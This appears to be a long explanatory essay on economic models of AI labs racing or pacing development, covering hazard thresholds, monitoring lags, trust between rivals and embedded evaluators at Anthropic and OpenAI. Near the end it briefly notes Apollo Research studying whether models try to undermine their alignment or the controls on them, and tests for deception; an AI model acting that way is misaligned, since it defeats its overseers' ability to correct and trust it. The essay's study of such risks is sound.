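| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Contest's part of the gap if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part of the gap if it goes second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

If AI is assumed to be less dangerous, companies have less reason to slow down, so a less decisive contest can explain the same speed. The fitted κ becomes so small that a year's lead multiplies a company's odds of winning by only about 1.12, instead of 2.5. The market is the same in both columns, so the estimate of how decisive the contest is depends on how dangerous one assumes AI to be.

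The fit fails if the full-speed probability is below about 12 percent. At 10 percent, a month's delay is worth 0.63 percent to companies with a research share of 50 percent, which is less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that applies without any contest. Companies would then go faster than the assumed share even if the prize were awarded by lottery.

This matters because surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that the model assumes a takeoff at full speed, so its probability should be higher than estimates that also cover slower development. But the companies' choices depend on what their leaders believe, and the model uses a single number for both that belief and the actual danger. If the leaders think the risk is below 12 percent, their current speed is not evidence of strong competition, even if the true risk is much higher.

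### If takeoff is faster

The fit also fails when the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because the same danger is then concentrated in fewer months. For a 9-month period, the exposure from a month's delay cancels more than half of what the extra safety knowledge saves, compared with about a quarter for an 18-month period. As a result, V peaks at a research share of 16 percent and falls beyond it, whatever the value of κ. This is why either extreme beat a 50 percent share in the earlier 9-month example.

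The race persists even when the fit fails. When Gan leaves κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, companies facing a 9-month period put 95 percent of their computing power into research and finish in 7 months, with a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. Removing the contest first still closes 91 percent of the gap.

Short takeoff periods are well within the range of current forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, which Gan cites, have medians of 9 to 18 months for this period, with a long tail of slower outcomes. In November 2026 the group moved its dates forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. If AI that fully automates coding had not yet arrived when the update was written, those scenarios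 would leave about 13 months or less for the whole takeoff period.

A slower takeoff makes little difference to the results. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent.

### How much slower a common rule could go

Gan also varied the other inputs one at a time, keeping the full-speed probability at 25 percent or higher. In these tests, removing the contest first closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. The finding that companies race faster than they would jointly choose is therefore much firmer than any particular number of months. The exact share due to the contest is less certain because it depends on the order of removal and on an assumed level of danger that experts dispute.

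The common rule in these comparisons, like the welfare measure of Han and colleagues, counts only the companies' own payoffs, not harms and benefits to everyone else. The companies also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't speed up late or react when a rival pulls ahead.

The 69-month figure also depends on no outside rival catching up in the meantime. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent. The period then lasts 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. An American rule with this limit would achieve 28 of the 69 percentage points, and the rest would require cooperation from foreign rivals or a longer lead over them.

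## Racing and slowing down when speed can change at any time

Companies in Gan's model can't react to one another during the takeoff period. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment while each watches the other's capability. They ask when firms that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. The answer depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down.

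### The firms and the safety threshold

Speeds range from 0 to 1, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time.

The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, both firms face a hazard of disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard may jump as the frontier crosses the threshold, and may keep rising as the gap widens. Because the hazard depends on the frontier's position and not its speed, firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until the threshold catches up.

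A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB),

where α is greater than β and both are positive. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Development itself costs nothing. Firms discount the future at a rate r, which must exceed α − β. Otherwise a race without disasters would be worth an infinite amount.

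The examples below use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a hazard that is constant above the threshold. The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, profits grow by about 10 percent a year when both firms race, the firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and a hazard of 0.9 means 9 percent a year.

### What racing and pacing firms do

Most of the results concern Markov-perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current state (the two capabilities and the threshold) and neither firm can gain by changing its strategy in any state. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, speeds may depend on everything that has happened so far, and neither firm can gain by changing its strategy after any history.

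Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed in every state. The pacing strategy is more complicated:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it, knowing that the follower will race. It may wait for the follower at once, by moving at speed g if it is on the threshold or pausing if it is above. It may also race further ahead before waiting, or never wait at all.
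- Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and move at speed g once they are on it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are too far above it, they race.

The follower can race safely because the hazard depends only on the frontier. Catching up quickly also shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to wait. If each firm's system posed its own danger, the follower's racing would be risky.

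Under the last rule, a slowdown can come too late. At a hazard of 0.9, level firms pause only if the threshold will reach them within 0.12 units of time, or about 15 months on the ten-year scale. A longer wait isn't worth it to them because their profits don't grow during the pause and the hazard stays as high as before.

When speed can change at any instant, a pair of strategies may also allow more than one path. Suppose a firm's rule is to move at speed g when it is exactly on the threshold and to race otherwise. When the firm reaches the threshold, it could stay there or pass straight through. Both paths follow the rule, because the firm's speed at a single instant has no effect on its capability. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define which paths count as following a strategy, and each firm values a pair of strategies by the best path the pair allows.

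### Three ranges of hazard

The main theorem divides hazards into three ranges.

| Hazard | Racing strategy | Permanent pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Stable | Not stable |
| Between the two cutoffs | Stable | Stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not stable | Stable |

The cutoffs measure the profit growth that firms lose by slowing down. If both firms slow from 1 to g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), because the harm from its rival's progress also shrinks. Pacing together is worthwhile when the hazard it avoids exceeds this loss. A firm that slows alone loses (1 − g)α. For a leader that can avoid the hazard by itself, pacing alone is worthwhile when the hazard exceeds that loss.

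In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When both firms pace along the threshold, profits grow at a rate of 0.5, so each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its initial rate of profit. When both race, profits grow at a rate of 1 and the hazard acts like extra discounting, so the multiple is 1/(2 + hazard). When a leader paces on the threshold while a distant rival races, the leader has level profits and no hazard, so its multiple is 1/3.

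| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

At 0.3, both firms do better by racing. Each can secure 0.435 by going at full speed, whatever the other does, so neither would keep to an agreement to pace forever, or want one. This is a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. But on the ten-year scale, the chance of a disaster is still 26 percent in the first decade, and a disaster is certain eventually.

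At 0.9, both firms would rather slow down together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. Suppose the firms are level at the threshold and one slows to 0.5 while the other races. The racer still moves the frontier above the threshold as fast as before, so the slower firm faces the same danger. It also falls behind, and its payoff drops from 0.345 to 0.256.

A leader can at least remove the danger temporarily by pacing. Suppose it is on the threshold with its rival 0.1 behind. If it paces, there is no hazard until the rival catches up 0.2 units of time later. But the leader's profit doesn't grow during that time, because its own progress adds 1 to the growth rate and the rival's subtracts 1. Racing would have produced growth of 1 and a hazard of 0.9, a net advantage of 0.1.

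If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448. Fudenberg and Koh give the same two figures for a hazard that rises gradually from zero. If the rival instead paces after catching up, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader.

**At 1.2**, racing gives the leader growth of 1 but also a hazard of 1.2, so a leader on the threshold gains by pacing even if its rival never slows down. The racing strategy is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The theorem does not show that the pacing strategy is the only Markov-perfect equilibrium in this range.

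In the middle range, whether the leader waits for its rival depends on the size of its lead. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold waits if it is less than 0.29 ahead, which is about three years of full-speed development on the ten-year scale. With a larger lead it races forever, even if the rival would pace after catching up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a larger lead made the leader more careful when capabilities were public. Here the leader profits from its lead at every moment and has to give up all of it before joint pacing can begin.

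### Why the middle range is a coordination problem

If two level firms had to choose once, at the start, between pacing forever and racing forever, one firm's payoffs at a hazard of 0.9 would be as follows.

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Firm races** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

With fixed speeds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma throughout the middle range and nowhere else. Racing against a firm that never stops pacing is worth 1/(1.5 + hazard), which is more than 0.4 when the hazard is below 1.

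A firm that races cannot get 0.417 if its rival can respond. A rival following the pacing strategy starts racing as soon as it falls behind, so the racer never builds up a lead and gets only 0.345. Pacing against the same rival yields 0.4, so pacing is the best response to pacing. Racing is still a best response to a rival that always races. As in a stag hunt, both outcomes are stable and both firms prefer mutual pacing, so the obstacle to pacing is each firm's lack of confidence in how the other will respond.

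The Axios headline about a prisoner's dilemma among AI labs would be accurate for firms in the middle range only if they could not react to each other in time. If they can, slowing down when rivals do is in a company's own interest, so an executive who promises to do so has reason to mean it, and an agreement to slow down needs no outside enforcement.

The racing equilibrium also looks fragile when the firms are level. A firm that tries pacing and sees its rival race ahead can speed up at once, so it loses nothing by trying. But a firm that starts with a lead takes a risk, because it gives up that lead before it finds out what the rival will do. This depends on each firm seeing the other's progress immediately, so hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

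The freedom to restart also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never resume. If their two firms have the profit function used here and a hazard that rises with the frontier, then in every equilibrium they continue until the hazard reaches α, although both would do better to stop together at α − β. Between those two points, if one firm stopped, its rival would continue and the first firm could not respond. In the later model, the first firm can resume, so its rival gains nothing by continuing alone.

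### Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patience

When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it by an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth the same. The cutoffs then apply to the effective hazard, so a more dangerous technology always favors pacing.

Faster safety progress favors pacing because it brings the safe speed closer to full speed, so firms give up less growth by staying at the safe speed. The table shows this effect for a constant hazard.

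| Rate of safety progress, g | Cutoffs | Stable at 0.3 | Stable at 0.9 | Stable at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 and 1.6 | Racing | Both | Both |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing | Both | Pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Both | Pacing | Pacing |

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, a faster-moving threshold also has an opposing effect. Racing firms don't get as far above it, so racing becomes less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first, provided the hazard rises no more steeply at larger distances than at smaller ones.

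Even very fast safety progress may not eliminate the racing equilibrium. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. With g at 0.5, racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rises by at most about 7.5 per unit of capability. As g approaches 1, that limit falls only to 4, because racing firms then move only slightly faster than the threshold, so both the gain from racing and the danger become small. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level at the threshold, fast enough safety progress always rules out the racing strategy.

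Patience matters only if the hazard rises during a race. Patient firms give more weight to the later years, which are then the most dangerous. When the hazard rises by 6.4 per unit of capability, different discount rates have the following effects.

| Discount rate, r | Effective hazard | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Both |
| 6 | 0.53 | Both |
| 9 | 0.37 | Racing |

The technology is the same in every row of the table. A company will behave like the firms in the lower rows if its executives expect to leave in a few years or if it may run out of money.

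### When strategies can depend on the past

Firms that remember how their rival behaved have more ways to cooperate, but they still can't sustain permanent pacing at low hazards. A firm can always secure the racing payoff by racing. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium has level firms pace along the threshold forever.

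Fudenberg and Koh prove a stronger result for when the hazard is below the lower cutoff and r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). Every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold is then a permanent race. This is because each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, and under these conditions no other path gives the two firms as much in total.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the sum must be more than 5. The example has a discount rate of 3, so at a hazard of 0.3 the sum is well below 5. The theorem therefore does not rule out other equilibria in this case, such as ones in which the firms sometimes slow down.

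The second condition is there because patient firms might profit from letting one of them build up a large lead. Under the profit function, combined profits are higher when the firms' capabilities are unequal. If one firm has a capability of 2 and the other has 0, their combined profit rate is about 55, compared with about 15 if both have a capability of 2.

In part of the middle range, patient firms can exploit this by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. Each firm accepts the waiting because its own turns to race are so profitable. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can be an equilibrium if the hazard is constant and the discount rate r plus the hazard is less than α. For example, with α = 2 and β = 1, a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 would qualify. This cooperation earns both firms more than pacing would, but it reduces safety by taking the frontier above the threshold.

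The threat of a future race can also sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that grim trigger, with permanent racing as the punishment, works for a wide range of profit functions if two conditions hold:

- Each firm must prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing at every capability level the firms will pass through.
- The hazard must never exceed (1 − g)α, where α is now the smallest proportional gain in profit that either firm gets from its own progress. At higher hazards a firm might prefer not to carry out its threat.

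Unlike the ordinary repeated game, this game doesn't separately require a minimum discount factor, because the rival responds at once.

The first condition is demanding. Suppose two firms would rather pace at today's level, but both know that racing will become more attractive at some later level, perhaps because AI that can automate research would be worth far more. Then permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium, even today. The firms might still pace for a time, but the result doesn't cover that case. The condition must hold for each firm separately, so whether pacing can last depends on the firm with the most to gain from racing.

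Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium when r is greater than α and g is greater than one half. If one firm pauses, its rival has a reason to let the threshold catch up, because the rival would also lose everything in a disaster. The firm that paused benefits from this caution, so a firm may be able to guarantee itself more than the racing payoff. The same reasoning then applies one step earlier with the higher guarantee, and so on. This rules out equilibria with too much danger, because they would give the firms less than they can guarantee themselves.

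### How much depends on the assumptions

The main theorem in *Racing to Ruin* covers only two firms, but Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on the frontier also holds for larger groups. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop. The same is true of the next firm, and so on until the last one also prefers to stop. They don't extend the later model to more than two firms.

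A rough extension of the example suggests that more firms would widen the middle range. Suppose a third firm joins, and its progress lowers each rival's profit as much as the second firm's does. If all three race, their profits don't grow (2 − 1 − 1 = 0), so pacing together is better at any hazard above zero. But a firm that slows alone still loses growth of 1, so the upper cutoff doesn't move. The firms would gain more from coordinating, but each would have to trust the response of more rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise found that firms in a fragmented industry race even when they expect to lose by it.

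Counting the cost of development would make pacing more attractive. If running at full speed used up 15 percent of a firm's profit and half speed used half as much, two firms facing a hazard of 0.3 would slightly prefer pacing to racing. Only costs that a firm can still avoid have this effect, so money already spent on data centres gives it no reason to slow down.

**Growth and discounting.** Firms must discount the future faster than their profits would grow in a joint race. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, the model would require a discount rate of about 70 percent a year. The cutoffs also rise with profit growth. With the same doubling and g at 0.5, permanent pacing would be unstable at any constant hazard below about 35 percent a year. Rapid profit growth therefore makes self-interested restraint much less likely.

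**Safety progress.** The threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, but safety research uses the same chips as capability research. In Gan's companion paper, a company that moves all its computing power into safety research can halve the hazard in 2.9 months, compared with about eight months at the usual 5 percent share. If firms that slow down use the freed chips for safety research, g is higher when they pace than when they race, which would strengthen the case for pacing.

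However, better safety research slows the race only in some models. In Gan's model, companies speed up when safety research improves, because no speed is completely safe and safety knowledge only makes development less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress raises the speed at which firms can advance without any danger.

There is also disagreement about how fast the threshold is rising. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks the slowdown would have to last many years, longer than the American lead over China allows.

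If Lifland is right and the frontier is already above the threshold, the firms in the example would not wait long enough. Firms that are level with each other never pause for more than 0.34 units of time, or 3.4 years on the ten-year scale, however high the constant hazard. More patient firms would wait longer.

The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, but actual estimates of the danger from AI differ widely. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and its rival believes it is 0.9. The first races whatever the second does. The second can't lower the danger by slowing down when the two are tied, so it races too. The less worried firm therefore determines the outcome, even if its estimate is wrong.

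Firms might also learn about the danger along the way. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), learning comes from both developing a technology and waiting. Waiting preserves the option of stopping if the news is bad, which is a reason for restraint that Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't have. But some knowledge comes only from developing the technology further. For example, the paper calls the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers.

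In the model, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. At a hazard of 0.3, if each firm counted an extra loss of 0.4 from a disaster, equal to its own value when both pace, the value of racing would fall from 0.435 to 0.398, and both would prefer to pace. A catastrophe that killed many people would do far more harm than that. Firms that consider only their own profits can therefore all accept a race that is much too dangerous for everyone else.

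## What rivals can see of each other, and whether they trust each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can hold each other to a safe pace because each sees immediately when the other speeds up. Real AI companies see much less of each other. A company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and until then its rivals may not know how far it has advanced.

### Racing in secret

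At the end of the same paper, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals can see only what a firm has deployed, so L is also the monitoring lag. Only deployed models generate profits and danger.

Suppose both firms have been pacing at speed g and one of them begins to race. Its rival doesn't notice for L units of time, so it keeps pacing. When the rival finds out, it races too, but the cheater is already ahead by L(1 − g). The cheater keeps that lead because both firms then move at full speed.

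Pacing survives only if this lead is not worth the race that follows. With a constant hazard λ, the value of racing in secret, as a multiple of the firm's profit rate, is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term covers the time before the rival notices and the second covers the joint race afterwards. Pacing is an equilibrium if B(L) is no greater than the value of pacing.

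With the last section's numbers (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5), a is 1.5 + λ, b is 2 + λ and pacing is worth 0.4. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives the longest tolerable lag, L*:

e^(−(1.5 + λ)L*) = 0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ).

At a hazard of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.832. Its natural logarithm is −0.184, so L* is 0.184/2.1, or 0.088. At a hazard of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.232 and L* is 1.461/2.4, or 0.609.

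| Hazard | Racing, if the rival notices at once | Racing, if the rival never notices | Longest tolerable lag | If one unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.088 | 10.5 months |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.197 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.349 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.609 | 6 years |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any | Any |

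When the hazard is below 0.5, firms won't pace permanently, even if the detection lag is very short. When it is 1 or higher, they can pace at any lag, because a firm gains nothing by racing even if its rival never finds out. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, so better monitoring can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it.

The lags in the last column would be shorter in a faster race. If profits, dangers and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about a month at a hazard of 0.6 and seven months at 0.9.

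The assumption that hidden models are harmless also matters. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is about the dangers of AI agents that companies use internally. If a hidden model were dangerous as soon as a firm built it, a secret racer would face the danger for L units of time before earning anything extra. In the example, secret racing would then be unprofitable at any lag if the hazard were above 0.5. The danger would deter only firms that recognized it.

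### Stopping when the rival may not notice

In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July 2026, two firms move at a fixed speed and cannot restart once they stop, so a delay in learning what the other has done hurts the firm that shows restraint. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the danger disappears once both firms have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh compare these firms with an imaginary one that always believes its rival is about to stop. This firm assumes the rival's technology will stay at its current level, so it overestimates how far ahead each further step will put it. It continues until it reaches the first level of technology at which the proportional gain in profit from its own progress no longer exceeds the hazard.

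If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point in any equilibrium. Suppose both have reached it and one stops. The other then faces a frozen rival, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will follow. If it continues, it can do no better than it would against a frozen rival, and at this point that is worse than stopping.

The ceiling can still be very high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's prize grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of its technology, and a firm one unit ahead receives 73 percent of its prize instead of half. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4.

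| Where the frontier stops | Technology level | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lowest possible in equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Highest possible in equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

Perfect observation brings the race to an end in this example, but much later than both firms would like.

The paper then adds a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped makes no progress while its rival advances, collects profits and prolongs the danger. A firm that has heard nothing also can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news is late.

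Another example has a constant hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, and profits that rise at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own progress and fall at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. Since the hazard exceeds 0.5, each firm would stop immediately if it knew its rival would too. The table gives a firm's payoff as a multiple of its current profit rate. Stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.18.

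| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Payoff from stopping first | Payoff from stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 0.5 | 6.27 | 8.08 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

When the average delay is longer than 15 units, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. One equilibrium is then for neither firm ever to stop, which makes a disaster certain, but there are also equilibria in which both stop. Fifteen units is a very long delay, because a race lasts only one unit on average before a disaster. In this example, both firms stopping is so much better than racing that even a small chance of the rival responding in time justifies stopping first.

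With a shorter detection delay, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever, but it does better still by stopping second. A firm that keeps going until it hears that its rival has stopped gains a lead and avoids the risk of stopping alone. Each firm therefore waits for the other, which economists call a war of attrition. Firms gain less from waiting as detection gets faster, and under some further conditions, the expected distance they go past the stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

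### Trust in the rival

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. A firm whose leaders thought the danger was negligible wouldn't stop either, so the model also covers doubts about whether a rival takes the risk seriously.

Stopping beside a rival that never will is worth 0.74 in the example, which is 0.44 less than racing forever. A firm weighs this possible loss against what it gains if its rival is rational. With an average delay of 2, there are two ways to stop:

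- **Both stop at an agreed moment.** Each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other stopped. Against a rational rival, stopping on time is worth 10 and waiting for proof is worth 5.45. Stopping on time is better if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, a probability of about 9 percent.
- **One stops first and hopes that the other follows.** Against a rational rival, this is worth 3.24, compared with 1.18 for racing forever. It requires odds of at least 0.44/2.07, a probability of about 17 percent.

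These two thresholds create three zones of trust.

| Probability that the rival is rational | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop immediately, or nobody ever stops |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop immediately, and a permanent race between them becomes unlikely |

If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent.

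Faster detection changes the two thresholds in opposite directions. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also makes waiting for proof cheaper, and this undermines an agreement to stop at the same moment. Suppose the probability that a rival is rational is 8.3 percent:

| Average delay | Early stopping |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Possible, if both stop at an agreed moment |
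| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Impossible |
| Less than 0.56 | Possible, if one stops first and the other follows |

A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy cooperation that a larger improvement would restore. In this example, that happens only when the probability that the rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, some form of early stopping is possible at any speed of detection. Below about 5 percent, even instant detection doesn't help. These probabilities are low because the firms are patient and have a lot to gain from stopping. If the discount rate were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the 5 percent minimum would rise to 16 percent.

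Misplaced trust is also harmful here because a firm that stops can't restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the ceiling on the frontier would no longer hold, since threats to resume could support either a longer race or an earlier stop.

### When it is dangerous to know who is ahead

A firm may also learn how capable its rival is, which is different from learning whether the rival has sped up or stopped. In *Racing to the Precipice*, where the actor with the highest score always wins, public knowledge of capabilities could make a disaster more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so the actor with the highest score does not always win.

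In their model, two states race for a dangerous military technology. A state with score k (its capability minus its safety level, as before) beats a rival with score k′ with probability

e^(mk)/(e^(mk) + e^(mk′)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, the winner is random. If m is 6, a state 0.1 points ahead wins 65 percent of the time, and a state 0.5 points ahead wins 95 percent of the time.

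Disclosure has two opposing effects, which are easy to see if m is 6 and enmity is 0.9:

- If the states learn that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of only 0.37. The probability of disaster is 63 percent.
- If they learn that one is a full point ahead, the leader takes complete precautions and the other state chooses a safety level of 0.30. The leader wins 85 percent of the time, and the probability of disaster is 10 percent.

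When capabilities are private, a weak state cuts its precautions even if its rival is too far ahead to catch.

Averaged over all possible capability gaps, disclosure lowers the risk of disaster when the race is not very decisive and can raise it when small leads settle the outcome. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with capabilities from 0 to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, disclosure begins to raise the risk when m, the decisiveness of the race, passes about 6. The increase can be small. If m is infinite in that example, the probability of disaster is about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are public or private. Disclosure does more harm when capabilities vary more widely.

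Two Cold War cases illustrate the opposing effects of revealing capabilities. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, a public demonstration by a close rival, made the United States speed up its own satellite program.

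These cases are weak evidence for the model, because the main danger in the missile race was the buildup itself, whereas the danger in the model is an accident caused by skipping precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, American officials could forecast the remaining work and were spending heavily in secret. If AI is now close to surpassing top experts, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, it may be at the stage where publishing capabilities does more harm than good.

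### Knowing a rival's speed without knowing its position

The case for transparency and the warning against it concern different kinds of knowledge.

| What a rival learns | Can it respond? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| That the other firm has sped up | Yes, by racing too | Learning sooner makes pacing easier to sustain |
| That the other firm has stopped | Yes, by stopping too | Learning much sooner helps, but a smaller improvement can hurt if trust is low |
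| Who is ahead, before a single choice of safety level | Only by changing its own precautions | Lowers the risk unless small leads decide the race |

Emery-Xu and colleagues model states that, like the actors in *Racing to the Precipice*, choose only once and so can't retaliate. They acknowledge that information plays a different role when states can make agreements and respond to each other's behavior.

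In practice, it is hard to separate knowing how fast a rival is moving from knowing who is ahead. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model work out each other's speed by watching capability, which also shows who is ahead. Knowing who is ahead can discourage restraint in this model too, because a leader far enough ahead will not wait for its rival.

An inspector could report only whether a company had stayed within an agreed speed limit. Rivals would then know whether to retaliate without learning how close the race was.

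### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by opening their internal research to an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, an outside specialist who works inside the company. Amodei had made a similar argument in September 2026, calling such access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) quotes and disputes the pledge.

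Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six-member team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

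OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which each organization works within an agreed scope:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
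- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Neither project is about how fast OpenAI is advancing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that the pilot also appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but likewise concluded that OpenAI had not kept the promise.

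Evaluators with broad access can see a hidden acceleration long before a product release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), about a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak to employees. They can then tell the public whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. Apollo Research may also explain the limits of its access, which would help rivals judge how far to trust a reassuring report.

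**What they can't reveal.** Anthropic says it can't publicly share information about computing power and training, because it may be commercially sensitive. A rival would need that kind of information to estimate Anthropic's speed for itself. The information would also help the rival work out who is ahead, so there is a safety argument for keeping some of it private. Reporting only whether the company had kept to a speed limit would avoid this problem, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not agreed on one. Anthropic also acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

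Reports also take time. METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026, and published its report on May 19. If a company had sped up on the first day, its rivals would have waited three months to read about it. That delay is well within the 10.5-month limit in the earlier example with a hazard of 0.6, but it would be too long in a race that moves ten times as fast. An evaluator that stayed in the company could raise an alarm sooner, if its agreement with the company allowed that.

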